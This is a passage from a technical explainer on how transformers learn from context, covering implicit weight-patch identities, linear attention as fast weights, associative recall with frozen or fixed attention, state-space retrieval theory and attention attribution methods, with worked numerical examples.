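$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original weights with the context give $Wa_C=(3,1)$. The changed weights are $\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, and without the context they also give $(3,1)$.

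A second query token has attention output $(0,1)$ without the context and, like the first, $(1,1)$ with it, so the correct result is again $(3,1)$. But $\Delta W$ sends $(0,1)$ to zero, so the changed weights give $(2,1)$, the same as the original weights without the context. Dherin and colleagues prove that the smallest patch never affects vectors at right angles to $a$. The second token needs its own patch, $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$. Larger patches can affect both tokens, but not always correctly. Adding $\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ to the original weights also gives $(3,1)$ for the first token, but it gives $(4,2)$ for the second.

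### Extending the identity to real transformers

In a real block, the attention output also stays in the residual stream, bypassing the MLP. The change to $W$ corrects the MLP's output, but the stream still lacks $\delta$, so Dherin and colleagues add $\delta$ to the MLP's final bias. This part of the weight change is just the context's contribution to the attention output, copied into a different parameter.

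They checked the identity on a ten-layer transformer trained for in-context linear regression. Each prompt held pairs $(x, y)$ with $y=\omega\cdot x$, with $\omega$ drawn at random for each prompt, and the model had to predict $y$ for one more $x$. Over 100 test tasks, the block outputs computed in the two ways agreed to about $10^{-6}$. Because the identity is algebraic, this agreement shows only that rounding errors do not build up.

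The original theorem covered only the last token and the first block. In December 2025 Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every position, every block and the usual arrangement of skip connections and layer normalisation. (A revised version of Dherin and colleagues' paper also covers stacks of blocks.) Let $f$ be the full input to the MLP without the context and $g_i$ the full input at position $i$ with it, both after normalisation. Then

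$$\Delta W_i=\frac{W(g_i-f)\,f^\top}{\|f\|^2}.$$

The condition now applies to the full MLP input, which includes the token's own vector, rather than to the attention output alone. Each position still has its own rank-one patch. Innocenti and Achour tested the formula on a five-layer regression model and found a close match. They also compared the patches' directions. Within one text, the pattern of similarities between positions looked much the same in every block, but the last token's patches showed no consistent relation across blocks.

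Most current language models have no MLP biases to absorb $\delta$. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, use other parameters instead. In Llama-style models, they add a second rank-one patch, to the MLP's output matrix. In Gemma, which normalises the MLP's output and multiplies it by a learned scale vector, they change that vector. Gated MLPs have two input matrices, and each gets a patch of the same form as $\Delta W$.

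Goldwaser and colleagues then had Gemma 3 generate text without its prompt, computing new patches for every token. One prompt was a request for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. In 32-bit arithmetic, every token matched what the original model produced with the prompt. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, 87.5% matched, because the formula for the scale vector divides by numbers that can be close to zero. A more stable formula raised this to 100%. Falcon-7B, which has no scale vector, matched on every token in both formats.

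### Why the behaviour stays in attention

Dherin and colleagues state that the weight change is "never performed on the hardware". The model runs its attention layers over the prompt as usual. Computing the patch also requires running them over the prompt, because $\delta$ contains $a_C$. Goldwaser and colleagues' algorithm first does a complete run over the prompt to record what each block should output, then computes patches that reproduce those outputs.

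Suppose someone switches off attention to the context in the two-dimensional example. The attention output for the first token returns to $(1,0)$, so $\delta$ and the patch both become zero, and the block outputs $(1,0)$ instead of $(3,1)$. This kind of intervention is evidence about observed location, and here it suggests that the context reaches the token through attention. The MLP still matters for what happens next, since $W$ determines how $\delta$ affects each neuron.

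The identity also depends very little on attention. For any non-zero vector $f$ and any target $g$, some rank-one change to $W$ makes its output for $f$ equal its previous output for $g$. In Innocenti and Achour's formula, for every position $i$, the patched block receives only the last token but returns the original output for token $i$, so the patch replaces the token itself as well as the context. Goldwaser and colleagues also cover the parallel blocks of models such as GPT-J, where the MLP does not read the attention output of its own block. A patch to the MLP can still reproduce everything that attention contributed.

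The identity also doesn't single out a layer. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that changing only the last layer's parameters could in theory reproduce the effect of the whole prompt. When they tried this, numerical errors caused trouble, but patching only the last few layers worked nearly as well as patching every layer. The same output is therefore compatible with many accounts of where the prompt's effect is located.

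In the earlier task of repeating the first word of a text, each possible first word has its own patch that makes the MLP at position 2 give the right answer. Selecting the right patch requires reading the first word, and the theorem still relies on attention for this token mixing.

Dherin and colleagues instead suggest that in-context learning depends less on the internals of attention than on an ordinary network's ability to turn a change in its input into a change in its weights. Their theorem holds for any layer that combines a token with a context, including those in recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. The block still needs a layer that mixes tokens, but as with gMLP, that layer need not be attention.

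### Comparison with fine-tuning

The weight description would be more convincing if the patches resembled real learning. Dherin and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer trained on the regression task. They added examples to the prompt and computed the patch at each prompt length. Separately, they removed the prompt and fine-tuned the same MLP matrix on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. The test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the patches stayed closely aligned in direction with the fine-tuning updates.

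This is suggestive, but the model is tiny and gradient descent is a natural solution to the task. The paper also writes the successive patches as steps of gradient descent, but concedes that the form alone means little, because any sequence of weight changes fits it if each step can have a different loss.

In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network. As the prompt grew, the difference between successive patches shrank towards zero with attention but not with the recurrent network. They offer this as an explanation of why recurrent networks learn less well from prompts. But under the formula, the difference between two successive patches is $W$ times the change in the token mixer's output, multiplied by a fixed row vector, so the experiment mostly measures how quickly that output settles. A softmax average over $n$ similar examples gives each about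 $1/n$ of the weight, so one more example changes the average very little.

### One patch for a whole prompt

The exact patches are useless for storing a prompt, because each new token needs another one. A single approximate patch would be more practical. Dherin and colleagues fit one by least squares: they compute $a_i$ and $\delta_i$ for a set of sample queries and choose the matrix $M$ that makes the sum of $\|Ma_i-W\delta_i\|^2$ as small as possible. If the vectors $a_i$ span the whole space, the solution is

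$$M=\Big(\sum_i W\delta_i\,a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

For the two queries in the example, this is the sum of their patches, $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, which is correct for both. If we add a third query with attention output $(1,1)$ that the context leaves unchanged, the best matrix becomes $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.67&-0.33\end{pmatrix}$, which is wrong for all three. For example, the first query gives $(2,\,0.67)$ instead of $(3,1)$.

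In their one-layer regression model, Dherin and colleagues fitted each patch to between 1 and 100 sample queries and tested it on 100 new ones. Patches fitted to few samples worked mainly on those samples, but the gap in performance between sample and new queries narrowed as the number of samples grew.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tried this on the language model Gemma 3 1B in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. For each task, they ran the model on 5 or 10 examples with and without an instruction, fitted a patch to each layer, and tested the patched model without the instruction.

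| Task | Instruction in the prompt (%) | Static patch, no instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply three one-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French word to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish word to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

The translation figures are similarity scores and the others are accuracies. The multiplication result is the best of ten steps, each tested on 20 problems, so it is slightly inflated. On another task, rewriting toxic sentences, the patch lowered the toxicity rate from 90.5% to 6.2%, slightly below the 6.7% achieved with the instruction. It preserved the meaning less well, with a similarity score of 62.2 against the instruction's 68.1. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the translation and capitals results as highly comparable to prompting, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 79.0% to 47.6%.

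Mazzawi and colleagues also tried to store new information, using a patch to replace a prompt that defined a made-up dictionary. With 32 entries, the patched model retrieved 91% of them when the questions had the same wording as in fitting, but only 42.7% when the wording differed. Even with four entries, accuracy fell from 100% to 83.3%. They attribute this to overfitting. The second query in the two-dimensional example would also suggest this result, since a new wording produces a different vector $a$, on which the patch may do little or do the wrong thing.

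Unlike the exact patches, a static patch is a real change to the weights. With the patch in place, the effect of "multiply the numbers" comes from the MLPs, though attention still has to bring together the three numbers. Fixed MLP weights can therefore approximate the effect of a fixed instruction, and the approximation seems to work best when the instruction changes every query in much the same way. But because the patched model is a different model, its behaviour is not evidence that the original follows the instruction in its MLPs.

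This work is the best support for the weight description because it explains a method that researchers had found by trial and error. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and they often compute that vector by averaging the difference between activations with and without some piece of text. Mazzawi and colleagues show that this average is the least-squares solution when one constant vector must approximate the context's contribution $\delta$ at many tokens.

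The matrix part of the patch has the same rank-one form as the edits researchers use to change stored facts. Dherin and colleagues take this as a sign that these edits and prompts act on the same mechanism. The shared form is weak evidence of this, because a rank-one change is the smallest change that can alter a matrix's response to one input.

### Linear attention as a matrix written during reading

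In one kind of attention, the model really does build a weight matrix from the text. Linear attention in its basic form drops the softmax and uses the raw dot products as coefficients. The sum can then be regrouped, as Irie and colleagues show:

$$\sum_{j\le t}(k_j\cdot q)\,v_j=\Big(\sum_{j\le t}v_jk_j^\top\Big)q=S_t\,q,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top .$$

The layer can discard the individual keys and values and keep one matrix $S$. It adds a rank-one term to $S$ for every token and applies the updated matrix to each query. Weights that change while a network processes its input are called fast weights. Irie and colleagues trace the connection between fast weights and unnormalised attention to work by Schmidhuber in 1993.

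Suppose the first token has key $(1,0)$ and value $(2,1)$. After processing it, the layer holds $S=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$. This is the same matrix as the patch in the earlier example, because a token patch is also a single key-value pair, with $a/\|a\|^2$ as its key and $W\delta$ as its value. A second token with key $(0,1)$ and value $(1,0)$ changes $S$ to $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$. The query $(1,0)$ now retrieves the first value, and $(0,1)$ retrieves the second. The query $(1,1)$ retrieves their sum, $(3,1)$, because without softmax the weights on the two values don't have to add up to 1.

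The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, while softmax attention must store a growing list of keys and values. For a given set of keys and values, the same matrix gives the exact attention output for every query. But it multiplies the query $q$ rather than the MLP input $a$, so the equivalent MLP patch still differs from token to token. Moving a context permanently into the weights is hard even with linear attention. According to Dherin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that an exact conversion is impossible in standard architectures, and had to add bias terms to linear attention to allow one.

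With suitable weights, linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues give a construction that follows earlier work by von Oswald and colleagues. In a one-dimensional case, suppose the task is to predict $y=\omega x$, the initial guess for $\omega$ is 0, the prompt holds one example with $x=1$ and $y=2$, and the query is $x=3$. One gradient step of size 0.5 on half the squared error moves $\omega$ from 0 to 1, so the prediction is 3.

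In the linear-attention version, the example's value is $(1,2)$, its key is $-0.5$ and the query is 3. The key times the query is $-1.5$, so the layer adds $-1.5\cdot(1,2)$ to the query token's vector $(3,0)$ and gets $(1.5,\,-3)$. A linear output layer with weights $(0,-1)$ then returns 3. The construction proves that a layer can do this, but it doesn't show whether trained softmax models do.

### Models that update their weights while reading

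Some models actually make the kind of weight change that Dherin and colleagues' theorem uses only as a description. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a transformer whose attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. As the model reads a long text, it continues to train on next-token prediction, which compresses the text into its weights. The original training uses meta-learning to find starting weights that make this later learning work well.

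The paper reports that, in models with 3 billion parameters trained on 164 billion tokens, the method benefits from longer contexts in the same way as full attention, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two alternatives that keep a fixed-size memory, do not. The method's time per token stays constant as the text grows, so it is 2.7 times faster than full attention at 128,000 tokens.

In such a model, the contrast between weights fixed in training and keys and values that come from the text is no longer sharp. Once an MLP's weights change during reading, its keys and values come partly from the text, and the proof that MLPs cannot mix tokens no longer applies. Irie and colleagues' result on gradient descent shows what replaces it. If a linear layer takes one gradient step after reading $x_1$, with error signal $e_1$, its output at the next position is

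$$W_1x_2=W_0x_2+(x_1\cdot x_2)\,e_1 .$$

The second term is unnormalised attention from position 2 to position 1. A network without attention heads could therefore, in principle, use weight updates to carry the first word of a text to the second position. Repeating an earlier word requires attention or another token-mixing layer only if the model's weights stay fixed while it processes the text.

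## Looking up an earlier item when attention weights are fixed or frozen

In the earlier task of repeating a text's first word, the wanted word is always at position 1, so a head can use the same attention weights for every text. Most lookups are harder. A model that has read "Hakuna Matata means no worries" and then meets "Hakuna Matata means no" should predict "worries", wherever the phrase first appeared. Researchers call this associative recall, or key-value retrieval. The text lists pairs of a key and a value, then repeats one of the keys, and the model has to return the value that followed it. (These keys and values are tokens in the text, not the vectors that a head computes.)

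### Why one mixing matrix fails on two pairs

The shortest useful example has two pairs. After "A 3 B 7 A" the answer is 3, and after "A 3 B 7 B" it is 7. The answer is at position 2 in the first text and position 4 in the second, but a fixed mixing matrix gives position 5 the same weights in both. If it weights positions 2 and 4 equally, 3 and 7 get equal support. If it gives position 2 more weight, the prediction for the second text is wrong.

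Position 5 also holds the query token, but this does not help as long as everything is linear. Let $D$ be the logit of "3" minus the logit of "7". With fixed mixing and a linear output, each token makes a separate contribution to $D$. If the keys are always A and B in that order, then

$$D=a(v_1)+b(v_2)+c(q),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two values and $q$ is the query. When the query is A, $D$ must be positive for the values (3, 7) and negative for (7, 3), so $a(3)+b(7)$ must exceed $a(7)+b(3)$. When the query is B, it must be smaller. No weights satisfy both conditions.

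An MLP after the mixing can solve the problem. Suppose that one fixed head brings $v_1$ to position 5, another brings $v_2$, and a number $s$ is 1 if the query matches the first key and 0 if it matches the second. For values between 0 and 10, an MLP can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_1-10(1-s)\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_2-10s\big),$$

which equals $v_1$ when $s=1$ and $v_2$ when $s=0$. The MLP now does the selecting, while the attention weights stay the same for every text. The drawback is that position 5 has to hold all the candidates at once. With 30 pairs, this simple method packs 30 keys and 30 values into one vector.

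### Induction heads

Trained transformers usually select with attention instead, using an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. This requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies each token into spare channels at the next position. In "A 3 B 7 A", position 2 then holds "3, preceded by A" and position 4 holds "7, preceded by B". The induction head's query is the current token. At each position, its key is the preceding token and its value is the token itself. The query A therefore matches only position 2. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, position 2 gets a weight of $148.4/(148.4+4)=0.97$. If the last token is B, position 4 gets that weight instead.

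*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one attention layer is not enough for this mechanism because the value and the repeated key initially share no information. The paper studies the mechanism in a model with two attention layers of one head each. It omits MLPs because they are neither necessary nor useful for the task.

The induction head needs attention weights that depend on the content of the text, but a fixed matrix could replace those of the previous-token head with little loss in performance. In a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores in small two-layer models with idealised ones. He measured how much of the increase in loss from removing a head was recovered by each replacement. For the previous-token head, always attending to the previous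 position recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, so these simple matching rules still miss part of what the head does.

### Freezing parts of a transformer

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, test which parts of a transformer have to learn. (Yihe Dong also led the earlier work on rank collapse.) They compare a standard transformer of the Llama type with three variants:

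- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices of every head at their random initial values.
- Frozen-MLP does the same with all the MLP weights.
- MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, replaces the attention weights with a fixed matrix $I+W^M-\bar W^M$. Here $W^M$ is random, and subtracting its column averages $\bar W^M$ makes the weights at each reading position sum to one.

Training adjusts everything else, including the embeddings and the value matrices.

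In the retrieval task, each text has between 1 and 30 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 256 tokens. The k-hop task chains several lookups. In "adcada", the last "a" leads back to the previous "a", which is followed by "d". The "d" before that one is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c". The researchers used up to 16 hops and gave every model five layers. They also trained three of the models on Wikipedia articles and educational web pages.

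| Model | Retrieval (%) | k-hop (%) | Wikitext-103 (log perplexity) | Fineweb-edu (log perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 99.99 | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen-MLP | 100 | 99.89 | not reported | not reported |
| Frozen-QK | 97.01 | 96.73 | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| MixiT | 11.24 | 48.58 | 3.73 | 4.08 |

MixiT's retrieval score is no better than guessing a random value from the list. List lengths are uniform between 1 and 30, so such guesses would be right about 13% of the time. MixiT may have learned which tokens are candidates, but it apparently hasn't learned which one belongs to the query.

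The language-modelling gaps look small because perplexity is reported as a logarithm. On Wikitext, the standard model's perplexity is 16.1 and Frozen-QK's is 21.5, a third higher. On Fineweb-edu, Frozen-QK's is only 12% higher, so the researchers' description of it as competitive fits that dataset better. MixiT's perplexity is 2.6 times the standard model's on one dataset and 2.8 times on the other.

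### Why frozen query and key weights still work

Neither Frozen-QK nor MixiT can learn query and key matrices, yet one solves retrieval and the other fails. The difference is that Frozen-QK's attention weights still depend on the text. Its scores are

$$x_i\,W_QW_K^\top\,x_j^\top ,$$

and freezing the two matrices does not freeze the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. Training can change the embeddings and the outputs of earlier layers so that the frozen matrices produce useful scores.

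For example, let A be $(1,0)$ and B be $(0,1)$, and suppose that the frozen product $W_QW_K^\top$ is $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$. If the previous-token head copies tokens unchanged, the position after A stores $(1,0)$. Query A scores 0 against that position and query B scores 1, so the induction head retrieves the wrong value. Suppose training then changes the previous-token head's value matrix to swap the two coordinates. The position after A now stores $(0,1)$, so query A scores 1 and query B scores 0. The induction head now works, although its query and key matrices have not changed.

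Dong, Noci and colleagues show attention patterns from a two-layer Frozen-QK model that fit this account. In the first layer, each token attends to the previous one, and in the second, the query attends to the right value. They illustrate this with one example and do not intervene on the heads. Learning the query and key matrices still helps somewhat, since Frozen-QK's accuracy falls sooner than the standard model's as the lists get longer.

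The paper also gives a theorem that one layer of attention with frozen random query and key matrices, followed by an MLP, can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs. The proof wrongly claims that sums of attention outputs can do this without the MLP. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so every head's output there is linear in $x_1$, and no sum of such outputs can approximate a nonlinear function of $x_1$. The theorem may still hold, because the MLP could supply the nonlinearity, but it does not limit the number of heads or show that training would find suitable weights.

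### What fixed random mixing can do

MixiT matches or slightly beats the standard transformer on several other tasks. It scores 100% on adding ten-digit numbers, compared with 98.58% for the standard transformer, and both score 100% on addition modulo 599. MixiT also scores 96.17% against 95.80% on deciding whether 40 brackets balance, and 92.56% against 90.55% on classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative.

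In the addition tasks, each digit or number is always at the same position, so the model does not need to search for it. The bracket task depends on running counts, which a fixed matrix can provide, and the sentiment of a review depends on many words at once. Dong, Noci and colleagues suggest using MixiT's score as a test of whether a task needs reasoning from context. A good score shows that a task doesn't need attention weights that depend on the text, but a bad score is harder to interpret because MixiT's mixing matrix is random as well as fixed.

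MixiT's accuracy on the bracket task also rose with the number of random matrices, from 78% with 4 heads to 92% with 256, in models of the same width. The researchers attribute this to the MLPs having more mixtures to use, as in the two-pair example. Yelp accuracy did not change with the number of heads.

MixiT and Frozen-QK also differ in how they represent position. Frozen-QK follows the Llama design, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and so gives the heads direct information about distance. MixiT has no queries or keys to rotate, so it adds a learned position vector to each token embedding. Its mixing weights can also be negative, unlike softmax weights. A cleaner comparison would use the same position encoding in both models.

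The number of trainable parameters and rank collapse are less likely explanations of MixiT's failure. Frozen-MLP trains the fewest weights, because in this design the MLPs hold three quarters of the layer weights and the query and key matrices an eighth, yet it retrieves perfectly. Random mixing could easily cause rank collapse, but MixiT's matrix is designed to prevent it, and the model still adds ten-digit numbers perfectly with 16 layers.

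### Memorisation shows the opposite pattern

In another experiment from the same paper, the models had to memorise 262,144 random key-value pairs. There are 512 possible values, so each pair holds 9 bits and the whole set holds 2.36 million bits. The answer is no longer in the text, so a model can produce it only from its weights.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bits per trainable parameter | Trainable parameters |
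|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 2.98 | 790,400 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19 | 1.13 | 394,880 |
| Frozen-QK | 69 | 2.25 | 724,352 |
| MixiT | 67 | 2.18 | 724,736 |

(The paper's prose swaps the figures for Frozen-MLP and Frozen-QK. The accuracies and parameter counts confirm the table: 69% of 2.36 million bits, divided by 724,352, is 2.25.)

Freezing the MLPs leaves retrieval intact but reduces memorisation the most. Having fewer trainable parameters explains only part of this drop, because storage per remaining parameter also falls by more than half. Fixing the attention weights altogether ruins retrieval, but the model memorises almost as much as it does when only the query and key matrices are frozen.

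Dong, Noci and colleagues conclude that the MLPs do most of the memorising but attention helps. The standard model has 66,048 more trainable parameters than Frozen-QK and stores about 730,000 more bits, or about 11 bits per extra parameter. This is far more than either model's average per parameter, so the extra parameters seem to make the other parameters more useful. However, the standard model got every pair right, so the task did not reach that model's limit. All four models trained for the same 10,000 steps, so some of the lower scores may reflect slower learning rather than less capacity.

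### Fixed mixing with learned filters

A learned fixed matrix might do better than MixiT's random one. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained models that replace attention with convolutions, whose mixing weights depend only on the distance between two positions. Most of these models also use gating, which multiplies the result elementwise by another function of the input.

The study measured recall in ordinary text on tokens that complete a two-word sequence seen earlier in the same text but rare in training. On these tokens, which make up only 6.4% of the total, an attention model with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.16. Hyena, a gated convolution model with 158 million parameters, had 5.00, and a plain convolution model had 25.62. On the remaining tokens, Hyena was slightly better than attention, at 12.28 against 12.45. Across the gated convolution models,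 the recall tokens accounted for 82% of the average gap to attention. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on them than an attention model with 70 million, at 3.43 against 2.41.

Arora and colleagues explain this by the varying distances between an item and its repetition. A fixed filter must allow for every distance, whereas attention compares the tokens themselves. They prove that a gated convolution model must be wider to do several lookups in a longer text, while attention needs no extra width. Adding input-dependent operations, such as attention, to fewer than 10% of the layers, and only where two-word sequences repeat, was enough for the models to beat the transformer baseline on language modelling.

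Looking up an earlier item does not require softmax. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) builds on linear attention, which does not use it. Linear attention's fixed-size matrix limits recall because at most $d_h$ of the $d_h$-dimensional keys can be at right angles to one another. With more keys than that, a lookup also retrieves parts of other values.

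### The reply from state-space theory

State-space models, the best-known alternative to attention, keep a fixed-size memory in each layer and update it with every token. In the basic version, the update rule is the same for all tokens, which makes the layer a convolution with a fixed filter. Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024), in *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, accept that one such layer cannot choose which token to read, but prove that it can when combined with MLPs.

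In their main lemma, the last position has a query $q$, and every position has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. If the best key's dot product with $q$ exceeds all others by a margin $\delta$, then an MLP followed by a fixed convolution and another MLP can return the matching value to within any error $\varepsilon$. For fixed $\delta$ and key length, the network's size grows only as a power of $\log V$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $V$ is the number of earlier positions. It would grow much faster if the network simply collected every candidate at the last position. They apply the lemma to associative recall and to copying a whole input.

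So retrieval doesn't require attention weights that depend on the text. This weakens Dong, Noci and colleagues' argument that MixiT cannot learn an induction head because its mixing is linear. MixiT also has nonlinear MLPs, which may let it do what the mixing alone cannot. But Nishikawa and Suzuki's filters are carefully chosen waves, so their proof doesn't show that random mixing would work.

The construction is also impractical. For associative recall with $N$ different words, the bound on the width and the number of non-zero weights is proportional to $(\log N)^{13}$, which is nearly five billion for 256 words, before any constant factor. The weights may also have to be extremely large. Nishikawa and Suzuki compare their result with an earlier one by Massaroli and colleagues, where the number of parameters grows as $\sqrt N(\log N)^2$. That bound eventually grows faster, but for 256 words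 it is only about 500.

Memory is a separate limit. To answer a later question about any of 30 values with 127 possibilities each, a model that reads the text once must store at least 210 bits after the list ends, and more for longer lists. Nishikawa and Suzuki count parameters rather than bits, so their theorem does not remove this requirement. Attention meets it by storing the keys and values of every token.

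### Two circuits for the same predictions

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that training can produce a circuit of the kind Nishikawa and Suzuki describe. They trained two-layer transformers on random sequences drawn from ten possible states. In each sequence, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one, according to a table the model has to infer from the sequence. An induction head can estimate these probabilities by averaging the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

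The alternative circuit uses both MLPs. The first attention layer brings in the previous state, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors almost uniformly over the whole sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state to predict the next one. In trained models, Gibson and colleagues found that this circuit mostly identified which training table had produced a sequence. But when they forced the second attention layer to stay uniform, the model could still learn to predict sequences from new tables, provided its width was about $C^2$, where $C$ is the number of states.

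With a width of $C^2$, the average has one channel for each possible pair of states, so it can hold the whole table of pair frequencies. Ten states need 100 channels. In the retrieval task of Dong, Noci and colleagues, the same method would need 16,383 channels, one for each combination of key and value, while their models had at most 1,024. A more efficient encoding could use fewer, but the comparison suggests why retrieval is so hard for a model with fixed mixing.

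Which circuit appears depends on the training data and sometimes on chance. The model memorised the tables when there were few of them and formed an induction head when there were many. Near the threshold of about 94 tables, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models that differed only in their random seed. Some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Finding an induction head in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model has one, even if both have the same design and training data.

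### Retrieval in hybrid models

Hybrid language models contain both attention layers and state-space or similar recurrent layers, so either kind could in principle do the lookup. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention heads in RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They hid one sentence about San Francisco in a collection of essays and asked the models to retrieve it, using 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens.

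With all attention switched off while the models generated their answers, accuracy was 0% in all three. Repeating the text and the question did not restore it. A small share of the heads was enough, however. Michalak and Abreu kept those with the most concentrated attention and report near-perfect retrieval in Jamba with 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer. (The exact threshold is uncertain, since they also describe Jamba's accuracy dropping to zero at 6 heads.)

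They also changed individual attention weights in RecurrentGemma-2B. The unmodified model scored 50.3%, partly because its heads can attend only to the last 2,048 tokens. Blocking attention to the hidden sentence during generation reduced the score to 3.7%, while letting the heads attend only to that sentence raised it to 85.7%. Spreading the attention evenly over the sentence's words also gave 3.7%. In the cases they inspected, the weights had peaked on the word the model had to produce next, as an induction head's would.

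Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention in these models. This is good evidence of where retrieval happens in the trained models, though it rests on one hidden sentence and one question. It does not rule out that the recurrent layers could have learned to retrieve, because the attention layers were always available during training. Switching those layers off also gives every later layer inputs unlike those it was trained on.

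The claim that attention specialises in retrieval is less certain. Removing all attention from Jamba lowered its score by only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but by about 42 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Keeping five heads reduced the MMLU loss to six points. The large drop does not necessarily mean that the model lost knowledge, because it also has to find the letter next to the right answer, which may itself be a lookup.

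### Explaining why a head attends where it does

The distinction between fixed and input-dependent weights also matters for explaining a trained model's output. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how features, which are interpretable directions in the model's activations, influence one another and the prediction. To make these influences linear, the method freezes the attention weights at their values on the prompt, so each head becomes a fixed mixing matrix for that prompt.

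In "A 3 B 7 A", this means keeping the weight on position 2 at 0.97. The analysis then attributes the answer 3 to the token "3" at position 2, and none of it to the query. But changing the query to B would change the answer to 7. The query affects the answer only through the attention weights, which the method is not meant to explain.

In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. They write the vector at each position as a sum of features, $x_i=\sum_a f_a^{\,i}u_a$, where $u_a$ is a feature's direction and $f_a^{\,i}$ its strength. The score before softmax then splits into one term for every pair of features:

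$$x_iW_{QK}x_j^\top=\sum_{a,b}f_a^{\,i}f_b^{\,j}\,\big(u_aW_{QK}u_b^\top\big),$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features leave out. In the toy example, the whole score of 5 comes from the pair "current token is A" and "previous token was A". The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, so that researchers know which heads' scores to examine.

They tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The older graph showed only that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The new analysis showed that the responsible heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When they removed the feature for such names from the keys of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. With "Aunt Mary Sue", they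 found separate contributions from the attention to such names and from a match between "Mary" and the token after the earlier "Mary". The second is the standard induction mechanism, so the exact match is only part of the explanation here. This may also be why Scherlis's exact-match rule recovered only part of the loss.

Another example shows more clearly what we miss by holding attention weights constant. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depend on fairly generic features at the word "banana", which don't explain why the answers differ. Kamath and colleagues traced the difference to which heads attend to "banana". One group attends to it when the colour fits, and another group does when the colour doesn't fit. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries shifted attention from the first group to the second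 and changed the answer to "No".

The new method explains attention scores rather than weights, so it does not directly account for softmax competition. In "A 3 A 7 A", the score at position 2 would still be 5, but its weight would fall from 0.97 to 0.50 because position 4 matches equally well. The method computes the terms for every position, but researchers must look through them by hand to find which competitors mattered. The method also misses position in many models, because they add it inside the query and key computation, where features of the residual stream do not capture it. Kamath and colleagues leave open how a head chooses the most recent of several matching names.

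## In-context learning by an MLP that receives the whole sequence

An MLP that reads one position at a time cannot learn from examples elsewhere in the prompt, but an MLP that receives the whole prompt as a single vector can. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained MLPs of this second kind on small synthetic tasks and found that they learned from the examples in the prompt about as well as transformers that used the same amount of computation. This result is the strongest counterexample to the claim that in-context learning needs attention.

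### Two tasks and three architectures

The first task is in-context linear regression, as in the experiments of Dherin and colleagues. Each prompt contains eight examples with $y_i=\beta\cdot x_i$ plus a little noise, where $x_i$ is a list of eight random numbers and $\beta$ is new for every prompt, followed by a query $x_q$. Each example takes up nine numbers, as does the query, which has a zero in place of its answer. The plain MLP received all 81 numbers at once, while the MLP-Mixer and the transformer received them as nine tokens.

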